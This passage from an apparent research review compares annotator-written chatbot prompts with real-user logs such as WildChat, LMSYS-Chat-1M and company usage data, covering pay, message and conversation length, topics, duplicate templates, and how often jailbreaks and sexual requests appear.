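| Minutes, as annotators later reported | 60–75 | 30–45 |
| Answers corrected, main phase | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages, main phase | 17.1 | 7.3 |

In the main phase, the external annotators appear to have responded to their pay, but they seem to have saved time mainly by stopping earlier rather than by rushing through each turn. The times and lengths suggest that both groups spent somewhere between 7 and 11 minutes per turn. The external annotators also corrected a smaller share of the answers, about 71% compared with 92% for the other group. The times are rough because they come from a survey that only 24 of the 40 external annotators completed.

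The pilot makes it harder to blame pay for the whole difference. In the pilot, the two groups wrote conversations of almost the same length, and IBM told both that their questions were too easy for the assistant. The internal annotators could discuss this feedback with the researchers in meetings and private messages, while the external annotators got revised instructions through an intermediary. If IBM used the same pay arrangements in the pilot, something besides pay must have contributed to the later gap. Pay may still have affected how each group responded to the feedback, because longer conversations reduced the external annotators' hourly earnings but not the internal annotators'.

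The groups also differed in other ways. Most of the internal annotators were over 60 and had at least five years' experience, while two-thirds of the external annotators who answered the survey had less than three. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment.

The external company's own checkers rejected 309 of 800 conversations before IBM's annotators reviewed a sample of the rest. The IBM annotators accepted 69% of the external group's conversations and 87% of their own group's. The gap may partly reflect a preference for familiar work. One reviewer rejected a conversation because its first three questions "are all asking about the same difference". In another conversation, three of the four questions had no answer in the documents.

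Hourly pay and fees each have advantages for a developer. The external group produced about 5,000 conversations over the year, compared with the internal group's 1,500, and Rosenthal and colleagues found the external group's conversations more diverse. Forty people who each write short conversations can cover more subjects than seven people who write long ones. A developer might prefer the forty for learning what people ask and the seven for learning how a conversation develops.

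IBM's standards also discouraged easy questions. Annotators could undo a question if the assistant answered it correctly straight away, because it wasn't challenging enough. This made sense for testing the assistant's weaknesses, but conversations with real users also include the questions it answers correctly the first time.

### When a model writes the annotator's messages

An annotator who is short of time or ideas can ask another chatbot for help. One Kenyan annotator told Dzieza that he ran several accounts in different countries, used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes, and got high marks for quality. When they spoke, he was using ChatGPT to rate another chatbot's replies on seven criteria, but getting it to write the user's messages would have been at least as easy.

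Kilcher and colleagues also thought that some OpenAssistant volunteers might have automated their entries, despite the project's efforts to stop people copying replies from elsewhere. The volunteers were unpaid, but automated entries could still earn points. Neither source gives an estimate of how common the practice was.

IBM's study gives some idea of what such messages might do to the data. Its researchers had a language model generate 200 conversations about the same documents. These averaged 5.9 turns but drew on only 4.6 different passages, while the external annotators' shorter conversations drew on 7.3. The model's questions evidently kept returning to the same material. Reviewers still accepted about 70% of the generated conversations they checked, roughly the same share as for the external annotators, so a reviewer looking for good conversations might miss an annotator who was pasting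 in a model's questions.

IBM's researchers openly generated these conversations using their own method. An annotator might get more variety by giving the model a topic or rewriting its suggestions. But if annotators just asked the model for a typical user's question and pasted in the result, the dataset would record a model's prediction of what users ask as if it were a person's request.

### How common these habits are

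Interviews can reveal what a finished dataset would hide. Anna's conversations might look like those of a curious person with wide interests, and only Anna could explain that she had run out of ideas. But the interviews can't show how many annotators are in her position. Many of the people Dzieza spoke to labelled images or other material and never chatted with a model. Most of the workers asked for pseudonyms because they feared losing access to the platforms. People with a complaint may be keener to talk to a journalist, while people who break the rules have good reason to keep quiet, so the interviews could overstate or understate these problems.

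The more recent accounts are mostly about deadlines, pay and judging replies, so they don't help much with this question. The narrator of *I Work in Hollywood*, for instance, took a job as a generalist annotator at $52 an hour and began by reading a conversation between a user and a chatbot, a task that didn't require them to think of anything to ask.

Even a good survey of annotators could give the wrong impression of the data, because a few people write much of it. In Anthropic's adversarial project, each of the 50 most prolific workers made about 1.6% of the attempts on average, while each of the others made less than 0.1%. If five of the 50 relied on templates, they could produce 8% of the dataset despite being less than 2% of the workforce. Five of the others would typically produce less than 0.5%.

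Developers could measure how workers' requests change over time if they gave each worker an anonymous number and kept that worker's conversations in order. They could compare a worker's tenth conversation with the same person's three-hundredth. If fatigue is the main problem, the later conversation should more often repeat an earlier request. If Bai and colleagues are right about experienced workers, its subject should be more obscure.

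## Who is in the real-user logs and who is missing

To judge whether annotators' requests are too short or too easy, researchers have to compare them with other people's requests. They usually use WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, because both are large and public. But each came from a free website that suited some people much better than others, and near-identical prompts make up a large part of both.

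### Two free websites

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and demonstrations. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their chats. The public release contains 1,039,785 conversations from 9 April 2023 to the end of April 2024. They came from 204,736 IP addresses, which identify internet connections and only roughly correspond to people.

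WildChat's free access to GPT-4 was most useful to people who couldn't easily get it elsewhere. OpenAI charged for GPT-4 at the time and didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, which together account for about 30% of WildChat's IP addresses. Ai2, the research institute that distributes the data, says the service mainly attracted developers and other people connected to IT. Links on Reddit brought in more visitors, probably from a few particular communities. The researchers suspended GPT-4 from July to October 2023 for budget reasons, so the log for those months contains only conversations with GPT-3.5.

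*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations collected from 210,479 IP addresses between April and August 2023. The team's website offered a demonstration of Vicuna, an open model, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors compared two models side by side. The team regularly published a leaderboard to keep people interested. Visitors could choose from 25 models, but one version of Vicuna accounts for 490,712 of the conversations and GPT-4 for only 7,304. People with urgent work could have found better help elsewhere then, which fits the team's view that most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

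People trying out a model have a purpose of their own, so they count as real users. But someone comparing two models might ask a riddle they already know the answer to, which a person who needs help has no reason to do. Visitors to the Arena could also vote for the better reply, much as a volunteer annotator would. Zheng and colleagues warn that the log may include questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, two standard tests of language models, but don't estimate how many.

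### Repeated prompts and scripts

Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, tried to separate people from scripts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They started with its 777,000 English conversations and removed those whose first message appeared more than three times or had the same first or last 25 characters as others. This left 295,000 conversations (38%).

This probably overstates automation. "Write a short story about" is exactly 25 characters long, so the rule could mistake people who wanted different stories for a script. People also paste the same text repeatedly. Schneider and colleagues found "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt" almost 1,000 times and took this as a sign of automation. But Zheng and colleagues reproduce a conversation that looks more like a person reusing a saved prompt, because the user asks GPT-4 for a single dot, then requests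 a sexual story and revises it step by step.

WildChat has similar problems. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one template in as many as 81,196 conversations. It removed near-duplicates by searching first messages for recurring seven-word sequences, which left 384,336 conversations. The expanded release, WildChat-4.8M, is even more repetitive. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) applied the same kind of filter to the 1,016,665 English conversations new in that release and kept only 247,830.

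Stricter definitions of a duplicate remove fewer prompts. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports 2.3 million unique prompts from 3.2 million conversations after removing duplicates and blanks. Each conversation has at least one prompt, so at least 28% of the prompts were removed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a compromise, keeping up to five prompts from any group that shares the same first 100 characters.

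*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) traced the later spikes in WildChat-4.8M's traffic to templates for tasks such as translation and finding names in text. It also set aside 3,099 IP addresses that had more than 161 conversations each or appeared in too many places or languages to belong to one person. These made up under 0.2% of the addresses but about 21% of the conversations. Some presumably belonged to shared networks, such as those of offices and universities.

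A developer who runs a script through a free chatbot is still using it for their own purposes. Zheng and colleagues kept duplicates so that their log would reflect real traffic. Some repeated prompts may also come from many people. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports high duplication on Chatbot Arena within and across months, perhaps because visitors share favourite test questions. Removing the duplicates would hide how popular those questions are.

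Researchers comparing real users with annotators learn very little about how people talk to an assistant from thousands of copies of a translation template. They need to treat duplicates the same way in both datasets, because some of Anthropic's adversarial workers used templates too. Removing templated messages only from the logs would make real users look more varied, relative to annotators, than they are.

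### Anonymity and privacy

WildChat also contains jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. Zhao and colleagues found that many were exact copies of text circulating online. One, known as Narotica, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, about 18 times each on average. The seven most prominent jailbreaks appeared 9,845 times in total, so they occur in at most 1% of conversations. They would hardly affect a count of all requests but could noticeably inflate a count of forbidden ones.

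Zhao and colleagues and *Trust No Bot* (2024) both suggest that anonymous access may have encouraged sensitive requests. The consent screens could have had the opposite effect, since people may withhold things they don't want strangers to read. Many people weren't deterred, and the examples in *Trust No Bot* include users who revealed identifiable information about themselves and others. But the logs don't include anyone who read the agreement and closed the page.

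The researchers then removed some private material themselves. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues tried to delete names, phone numbers and similar details from the text, while for LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues tried to remove every conversation that contained them. A request to improve a cover letter could therefore stay in WildChat without the applicant's name but be dropped from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

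A browser extension can record people's chats without making them use a special website. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, built one that waits 24 hours before uploading a conversation, so that users can delete anything private. In a trial with ten people, half used the menu for rating or deleting conversations. Researchers never find out what users deleted.

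### What companies can see in their own traffic

Hicke and Tomlinson had access to Microsoft's records, so they could compare WildChat with a mainstream service. They sampled 11,905 people who used Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine, between April and September 2024. They used GPT-4o mini to label the purpose and subject of conversations from both sources.

They compared the mixes using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and higher the more the mixes differ. For purpose, WildChat's divergence was 0.34 from people who used Copilot on ten days or fewer and 0.26 from those who used it on at least 26 days. For subject, the figures were 0.28 and 0.19. WildChat therefore looks more like frequent use, though the match isn't close. Some of the remaining difference may come from Copilot itself, since many people used it to look up simple facts, as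 they would with a search engine.

OpenAI has a much larger population to sample. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers consumer accounts from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. The researchers analyzed 1.5 million conversations without reading any of them, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. The study left out business and education accounts, as United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes. It also left out people who weren't logged in, who may well be among the least frequent users.

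OpenAI now updates this research through a dataset called Signals. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains how the version that ran to December 2025 was made. Software first removed personal details from the messages, then GPT-5 mini labelled each one, with up to ten earlier messages as context. The sample excluded users who gave an age under 18 or opted out of having their messages used for training. It also excluded deleted conversations and banned accounts. Someone who asks about a divorce may be more likely to delete the chat, and banned accounts probably contain some of the worst misuse. OpenAI's data may therefore understate how often people make private or forbidden requests.

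The sampling method also affects the results. The 2025 study chose conversations at random and then took one message from each. Signals chooses messages at random, so a conversation with 30 messages is 30 times as likely to contribute as one with a single message. OpenAI acknowledges that this changes some of the shares. It tested its classifier by comparing the labels with human judgements of WildChat conversations. This protected its own users' privacy, but the classifier might perform differently on messages from people unlike WildChat's users.

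The latest edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI says it probably underrepresents business and technical use. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers some of the missing business use. It uses automated labels for 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise, all from about six months after each organisation adopted it. The sample includes only organisations with an industry label and some usable job titles. Counts and colleagues (2026) also studied workplace tasks, in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

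Anthropic studies how people use Claude by taking snapshots of conversations and asking Claude a standard set of questions about each one, including whether it was for work, education or personal use. Anthropic's March 2026 report covers 5 to 12 February. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* says the sample contained a million conversations from Claude.ai and Anthropic's API, the service that lets other software use Claude. One week could easily miss seasonal work such as exam revision or tax returns. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic sampled more often, tracked use by the hour and separated Claude conversations from API traffic.

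Claude's users also aren't typical of chatbot users in general. In Anthropic's January 2026 report, ten tasks, mostly related to coding, made up 24% of the sampled Claude.ai conversations.

### How use has changed since 2023

ChatGPT's users have changed considerably since the two public logs began. Among users whose names OpenAI could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By June 2026, over half of active users wrote mainly in languages other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users and that, in almost every country, people over 35 were sending a larger share of messages than a year earlier.

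On consumer accounts, personal use has grown faster than work use. The 2025 study found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. The work-related share kept falling until December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). Some of that fall may come from people moving their work to company accounts, which the data excludes. ChatGPT Enterprise's text output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026.

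On Bing Copilot, simple lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks over six months in 2024, while more people asked it to write things. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users changed very little, but people who joined later behaved differently from the start. The shift may therefore be due more to new users than to existing users changing their habits.

Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's June 2026 figures. This may suggest more learning, but the second figure can't fall, because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried. Hicke and Tomlinson instead divided each person's time on Copilot into quarters and counted the kinds of task and subject in each. They found a drop of roughly 10–30% between the first quarter and the last.

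The products have also changed since these logs were collected. LMSYS-Chat-1M and the first WildChat release record typed conversations with models from 2023 and early 2024. By August 2026, creating, analysing or finding images and other media accounted for 7.8% of messages on individual ChatGPT accounts. Comparing annotators' dialogues with the older logs can't show whether annotators now supply enough such requests.

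### Which comparisons each source can support

None of these sources gives the prompt distribution of real users in general, because each covers only a sample of real use. The public logs contain people's actual words, so they can show that real users make requests that annotators don't, but they are much less reliable for estimating how common those requests are. Companies can estimate that for their own customers, but outsiders see only the totals for each category.

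| Source | Useful for comparing annotators with | Poor guide to |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, without templates | Real users' wording, pasted material and follow-up messages | How often people in general make a request, especially a forbidden one |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, without templates | People trying out models, including fairly weak ones | Everyday use by people with little interest in AI |
| OpenAI's individual-account data | The broad mix of adults' requests, month by month | Wording, personas, topic drift and work on company accounts |
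| ChatGPT Enterprise data | Tasks that employees bring to a chatbot | Personal use |
| Anthropic's reports | The mix of tasks among Claude's users, particularly coding | Chatbot users in general |
| Hicke and Tomlinson's Bing Copilot data | Occasional and frequent users separately | Chatbots without a search engine, or use after September 2024 |

A difference between annotators and real users is more convincing if it appears in both public logs, since people came to one for free GPT-4 and to the other for a leaderboard. Comparisons still need data from similar dates. Anthropic's annotators wrote their published dialogues before ChatGPT existed, using weaker models than GPT-4, so their requests might differ from WildChat's for those reasons as well as their pay or instructions. OpenAssistant is a closer match in time, because it released its volunteers' conversations in 2023, the year both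 logs began.

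## Annotator dialogues and real-user logs measured side by side

Annotators who build a dialogue with a model tend to write shorter messages than users in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Meta's annotators also kept their conversations going for longer. Researchers have measured both differences directly, though not always in the same way. They have also compared subjects, languages and unsafe requests, with less consistent results. There is much less evidence that annotators make easier requests, though many people assume they do.

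### How long the messages are

The table below shows the average length, in tokens, of messages from the user's side in each dataset. The standard deviation shows how widely the lengths vary. The table includes ShareGPT and Dolly for comparison. Dolly is a set of 15,011 tasks with answers written by employees of the software company Databricks.

| Dataset | Who wrote the user's side | Mean tokens per message | Standard deviation | Mean turns | Counted by |
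|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Paid annotators | 18.9 | – | 2.3 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Llama 2 preference data | Annotators | 31.4 | – | 3.9 | Meta |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 33.4 | 70 | 2.3 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Llama 3 preference data | Annotators | 44.5 | – | 3.8 | Meta |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Real users | 69.8 | 143 | 2.0 | Zhao and colleagues |
| ShareGPT | Real users | 94.5 | 626 | 3.5 | Zhao and colleagues |
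| Dolly | Databricks employees | 110.3 | 261 | 1.0 | Zhao and colleagues |
| InstructGPT, customers' prompts | Real users | 153 | 232 | – | Ouyang and colleagues |
| WildChat | Real users | 295.6 | 1,609 | 2.5 | Zhao and colleagues |
| InstructGPT, labelers' prompts | Paid annotators | 437 | 441 | – | Ouyang and colleagues |

The first four rows support the usual view that annotators write short messages. A message of about 19 tokens is about as long as "My cat hides whenever the new dog comes in. How long should I keep them in separate rooms?"

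Annotators write short prompts when they are chatting, but long ones when the format calls for source text or examples. Dolly's annotators and InstructGPT's labelers wrote prompts in advance instead of chatting. Some of Dolly's tasks include a passage to summarise or answer questions about, which makes them much longer. Many of the InstructGPT labelers' prompts contained several worked examples. The answers labelers wrote to these prompts had a median of 18 tokens, compared with 39 for answers to customers' prompts. That fits tasks such as labelling a tweet, where the whole answer might be "Positive".

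Real users can be as brief as annotators when they are looking up a fact. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had made public from five chatbots. Messages to Perplexity, which works like a search engine, averaged 33 tokens, almost the same as OpenAssistant's, while messages to ChatGPT averaged 142. *Search Arena* (2025) found a similar difference. By its measure, WildChat's prompts were more than ten times as long as those on a site where people compare chatbots that can search the web.

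The mix of tasks also affects message length. Llama 3's annotators averaged 36.4 tokens per message in general English conversations but 113.8 in coding ones. If 20% of their messages had been about code and the rest general English, their average would have been about 52 tokens, closer to LMSYS-Chat-1M's 70. At 43% code, it would have matched. Meta's annotators may therefore have written less than LMSYS-Chat-1M's users partly because Meta asked them for less code, and not because they were in a hurry.

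The token counts are also hard to compare because they come from different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Zhao and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both used Llama 2's, which tends to break Russian and Chinese into more pieces than English. Nearly half of WildChat's turns are in languages other than English, which makes its messages look longer. But this doesn't explain why they are so much longer than OpenAssistant's, because OpenAssistant is almost as multilingual.

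### Why a few long messages matter so much

WildChat's average is more than four times LMSYS-Chat-1M's, which is about twice OpenAssistant's. The two real-user logs therefore differ more from each other than LMSYS-Chat-1M differs from OpenAssistant, whose messages were written by volunteers.

A few very long prompts could produce most of this gap. Suppose 98 people each write 60 tokens and two people each paste in 12,000. The average is then 299 tokens and the standard deviation about 1,670, both close to WildChat's figures, yet 98% of these people wrote less than the LMSYS-Chat-1M average. Both figures are higher in the newer WildChat release, where Yan and colleagues found an average of 1,993 user tokens and a standard deviation of 8,800. Ordinary users are unlikely to have started writing nearly seven times as much, so the templates that fill parts of that release are a better explanation.

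Medians avoid this problem, because half of the messages are at or below the median length. InstructGPT's customer prompts had a mean length of 153 tokens but a median of 67. The labelers' prompts had a median of 324, so they were still much longer by this measure. *CASTILLO* (2025) found that half of ShareGPT's opening messages had about 65 tokens or fewer, while 5% had more than 1,400.

The figures in the table for Anthropic's and Meta's annotators are means, but they still put a limit on the median. At least half of the messages are as long as the median or longer, so the mean must be at least half the median:

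$$\text{mean} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{median}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{median} \;\le\; 2\times\text{mean}$$

The median message in Anthropic's data therefore can't be longer than 38 tokens, and the median in Llama 2's can't be longer than 63. Both limits are below the medians for ShareGPT and InstructGPT's customers, and Anthropic's is far below. This is good evidence that Anthropic's annotators typically wrote less than those real users, whatever the distribution of lengths.

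The comparison is still a little unfair to the annotators, because the ShareGPT figure covers only opening messages, which are probably longer than follow-ups such as "make it shorter". OpenAI's customers were using the Playground, where they had to put everything into one prompt. Anthropic's data, OpenAssistant and both logs are public, so researchers could remove templates from all four and calculate separate medians for openings and follow-ups.

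### How long the conversations last

Meta's annotators averaged 3.8 to 3.9 turns per dialogue, compared with 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.5 in WildChat, both logs of real users. OpenAssistant's volunteers averaged 2.3, which falls between the two logs.

These averages aren't strictly comparable either. Zheng and colleagues counted 2.3 turns per conversation in Anthropic's data, while Meta counted 3.0 in what appears to be the same release. Zheng and colleagues also counted 338,704 conversations, about twice Meta's number of comparisons, presumably because they treated the chosen and rejected versions of a dialogue as two conversations. OpenAssistant's dialogues branch wherever volunteers wrote alternative replies, so the number of conversations depends on how one divides the branches. Zhao and colleagues counted 46,283 conversations, and Zheng and colleagues counted 66,497.

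Meta split each Llama 3 dialogue into one example per turn. If it then averaged conversation length over those examples, a seven-turn dialogue would have counted seven times, making the average too high.

The median conversation in the logs is a single question and answer. Only about 41% of WildChat's conversations have more than one turn, and Yan and colleagues found a median of one turn for LMSYS-Chat-1M. The logs don't show whether people who left after one reply were satisfied or had given up. People who vote on replies may leave even sooner. In a separate release of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with votes, the average was 1.2 turns.

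A more recent dataset shows the same pattern as Meta's. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person chose two everyday tasks, worked on them with one of 20 models for up to ten minutes each, and noted their private reasons and reactions as they worked. *ThoughtTrace* reports a median of 8 turns, against 2 for both logs, but it seems to count every message as a turn. About a quarter of the user messages were first requests, which implies roughly four user messages per conversation. In this report's terms, the medians are about four turns for *ThoughtTrace* and one for the logs.

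Jin and colleagues' participants chose their own tasks, so scripts and minimum lengths aren't the only causes of longer conversations. However, the participants had ten minutes set aside for each task and used 2026 models, while the logs date from 2023 and 2024. People may have longer conversations with better models.

Some real users' conversations are longer than Meta's. Those in ShareChat averaged 4.6 turns, with a median of 2. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analysed part of the same collection and found an average of 7.5 exchanges for ChatGPT and 11.2 for Gemini, but a median of 3 for each and 1 for Perplexity. People may be more likely to publish a long, interesting conversation than a brief practical question. If so, shared conversations are a poor guide to typical length, but they still show that real users sometimes have long conversations without being told to.

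### What people ask about

Researchers disagree about the contents of a single log, which makes it hard to say how annotators' subjects differ from real users'. Zhao and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on 1,000 WildChat conversations and put 61.9% of opening prompts in English under creative writing or help with writing. Hicke and Tomlinson labelled a later release and found that creative writing and editing made up 21.6% of conversations with occasional users, plus 1.0% for professional writing. The results for coding vary too:

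- Zhao and colleagues' classifier put 6.7% of WildChat's prompts under coding.
- Hicke and Tomlinson put 14.5% of occasional users' conversations under programming.
- *Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations automatically, gives a range of 15–25% across WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The categories probably account for much of the disagreement, though the later release also contains different conversations. One scheme might label a product description as writing and another as marketing. Comparing WildChat's 61.9% with an annotator dataset labelled under another scheme could therefore show a large difference that came entirely from the labels.

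WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M differ from each other. *WildVis* (2024), which maps conversations so that similar ones appear close together, shows more creative writing in WildChat and a separate cluster of requests for prompts to use with Midjourney, an image generator. Anthropic's researchers also found the Midjourney requests, and they found more attempts in LMSYS-Chat-1M to test what a model could or would do. Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters and reported that most questions concerned coding and software. They had first removed prompts under 32 characters or over 1,536, which would have excluded a bare "hello" or a long pasted program.

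*From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) labelled a subset of WildChat and, within creative writing, counted 25,421 items of dialogue and scripted scenes, 20,323 of fan fiction, 8,304 of erotic stories and only 1,608 of poems and lyrics. A developer who asked annotators for "creative writing" might well get a larger share of poems and less crossover fan fiction.

OpenAI's customers sent yet another mix of prompts. Besides open-ended writing and brainstorming, the mix included prompts that labelers classed as chat (8.4%), rewriting (6.6%) and summarising (4.2%). The customers were trying out a service for building products, which may be why some of them had the model play a fictional assistant.

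Annotator dialogues have fewer published breakdowns, and these use different categories. In Llama 3's preference data, 82% of comparisons came from general English conversations, 7% from coding, 6% from reasoning and tools, and 5% from other languages. These shares mainly reflect what Meta wanted to collect. In Jin and colleagues' data, no single subject dominated, and nine subjects each exceeded 5%: travel, lifestyle, food, business, geography, education, relationships, health and technology. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) grouped prompts from recruited participants by similarity, but 32% didn't fit any group. A health and wellness group contained 1.4% of the prompts, including questions about running shoes for people with bad knees and skin care after 30.

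On this evidence, paid participants seem to ask more about everyday life than WildChat's users and less about fictional characters. They may still resemble chatbot users in general. Hicke and Tomlinson found that creative writing made up only 3.5% of conversations among occasional Bing Copilot users, compared with WildChat's 21.6%. Business and finance made up 9.2%, health 6.5% and programming 5.1%. A paid participant's question about knees and running shoes would fit in quite well among these conversations. Frequent Copilot users asked for creative writing more often, but still in only 6.4% of conversations.

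Researchers have rarely applied the same procedure to prompts from annotators and real users, but Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) did so for political issues in *IssueBench*. They removed non-English prompts, duplicates and obvious coding requests from five datasets, then used GPT-4 to pick out the prompts about political issues.

Anthropic's annotators seem more political than real users mostly because the first selection step removed a much larger share of the real-user logs. This is partly because the logs contain more languages and more code. The final selection contained 3.5% of the annotators' opening prompts, 2.1% of WildChat's and 1.3% of LMSYS-Chat-1M's. As a share of the prompts that remained after the first step, the figures are 9.2%, 8.0% and 6.8% respectively.

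PRISM is an exception, since about 41% of its remaining prompts were political. Its researchers wanted to record how people's preferences differ, which probably encouraged annotators to raise contested subjects. Annotators' interest in politics therefore seems to depend a good deal on the project.

### Sexual and abusive requests

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual, hateful, violent and similar content, on several datasets. It flagged almost no user turns in Dolly, 0.53% in OpenAssistant, 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% in WildChat. The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure comes from a sample of 1,000 examples and could easily be off by about a percentage point, but even then it would be several times OpenAssistant's.

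In WildChat, 88.5% of flagged user turns are sexual. Zheng and colleagues checked all one million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that about 5% contained a flagged message from the user or the model, and 62% of those conversations involved sexual content. A volunteer who writes for a public dataset under a username has an obvious reason to avoid such requests.

Real users are more restrained when other people will see what they wrote. The tool flagged 2.9% of user turns in ShareChat and only 0.16% in ShareGPT, which is less than in OpenAssistant. The rate seems to depend on whether people expect an audience, as well as on whether they are annotators. Instructions matter too, and Anthropic's adversarial workers would presumably have a high rate.

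The measured rates also depend on the tool. Detoxify, another classifier, flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user turns, but only 3.73% were flagged by both tools. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the true rate in WildChat is probably higher than 6.05%. Comparing datasets using the same tool is safer than relying on any single figure.

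### Languages, wording and repetition

Anthropic's annotators wrote in English, but OpenAssistant's volunteers were nearly as multilingual as WildChat's users. English made up 56% of OpenAssistant's turns and 53% of WildChat's, compared with 78% of LMSYS-Chat-1M's. Spanish made up 17.6% of turns in OpenAssistant and 2.7% in WildChat, while Chinese made up 4.1% in OpenAssistant and 13.4% in WildChat. These differences probably reflect where each project attracted people more than how volunteers behave.

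The number of languages in a dataset is less informative. Zheng and colleagues counted 154 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues counted 65 in the same dataset. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues included only languages that appeared in more than 100 prompts. If they used the same cut-off for LMSYS-Chat-1M, that would explain their much lower count.

Judging by OpenAI's labels, real users may have been somewhat less clear than labelers about what they wanted. Labelers marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts, which came mostly from customers, as ambiguous, compared with 5.1% of the supervised training prompts, which labelers mostly wrote. The difference was smaller in the validation sets, which OpenAI held back for testing (8.0% and 6.4%). The two kinds of data did not differ consistently in how often prompts spelled out constraints such as a word limit. About 26% of prompts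 did so in both training sets, but in the validation sets the figures were 29% for the mostly customer data and 21% for the mostly labeler data.

*A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the English grammar of seven collections, including Dolly, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT. Each sentence has one root word, usually its main verb, so the share of root words gives a rough sentence length of about 13 tokens for Dolly, 17 for OpenAssistant and 23 for ShareGPT. Pronouns made up 8.7% of OpenAssistant's words and 5.8% of ShareGPT's. Both differences would make sense if ShareGPT's users pasted in more documents and code, which a parser may treat as very long sentences. They don't necessarily mean that real users write more elaborately when typing their own words.

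The same survey offers little support for the idea that annotators repeat themselves more than real users. Zhang, Lin and colleagues turned each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far the prompts lay from the centre of their dataset. OpenAssistant and ShareGPT were equally spread out, at 0.79, and Dolly was slightly less so, at 0.75. OpenAssistant and ShareGPT also had the most similar vocabulary of any pair, but this isn't a very demanding test, because several of the other datasets were about narrow subjects such as medicine. Both had stock phrases, including "you to act as" in OpenAssistant and "please write in English language" in ShareGPT. The ShareGPT phrase looks like part of a reused template.

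Röttger and colleagues found plenty of repetition in their five datasets too. Of 396 clusters of political prompts, they discarded 94 because each consisted of near-identical prompts from a single dataset. They also removed 4,915 LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts that contained the word "hydrometry". These results don't show whether an individual annotator repeats themselves more than an individual user. To find out, researchers would have to compare annotators and users who wrote similar numbers of messages.

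Real users' wording is also less conversational than one might expect. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) divided 211,414 opening requests from WildChat into the request itself, any background, any role for the model, and the remaining words, such as "could you please". They compared these with requests people had made to each other on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. WildChat users put fewer and less varied words around their requests, even among requests phrased as conversation.

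A blunt message such as "2 page summary:" followed by an article is normal for a real user, so bluntness alone is weak evidence that an annotator was rushing. Zhu and colleagues found that people who kept using WildChat's chatbots moved from bare requests towards requests with more background. An annotator who starts a new invented problem every few minutes may become just as experienced with the chatbot but still have no background to add. The study included no annotators, so we can't tell from it whether this happens.

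### Can one dataset predict another?

Zhao and colleagues tried to compare whole datasets at once with a coverage test. They trained a copy of the language model Llama 2 7B on each dataset's opening prompts, using 70% for training and keeping 30% for testing. They then measured how well each copy predicted the prompts in the other datasets. For a prompt made up of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the measure is the negative log-likelihood:

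$$\text{NLL}(x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. For a ten-token prompt, the total is about 6.9 if every token has a probability of 1/2, and about 46 if every token has a probability of 1/100. A lower total means that the model assigns the prompt a higher probability. Zhao and colleagues reported averages over many prompts.

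The model copy trained on WildChat predicted OpenAssistant's and ShareGPT's prompts better than any other copy except the ones trained on those datasets. It also came close to the best scores on Dolly and on Alpaca, whose prompts a model wrote. The researchers plotted 10,000 opening prompts from each dataset on maps that place prompts with similar meanings near each other. WildChat's prompts overlapped almost completely with those of each other dataset and also covered additional areas.

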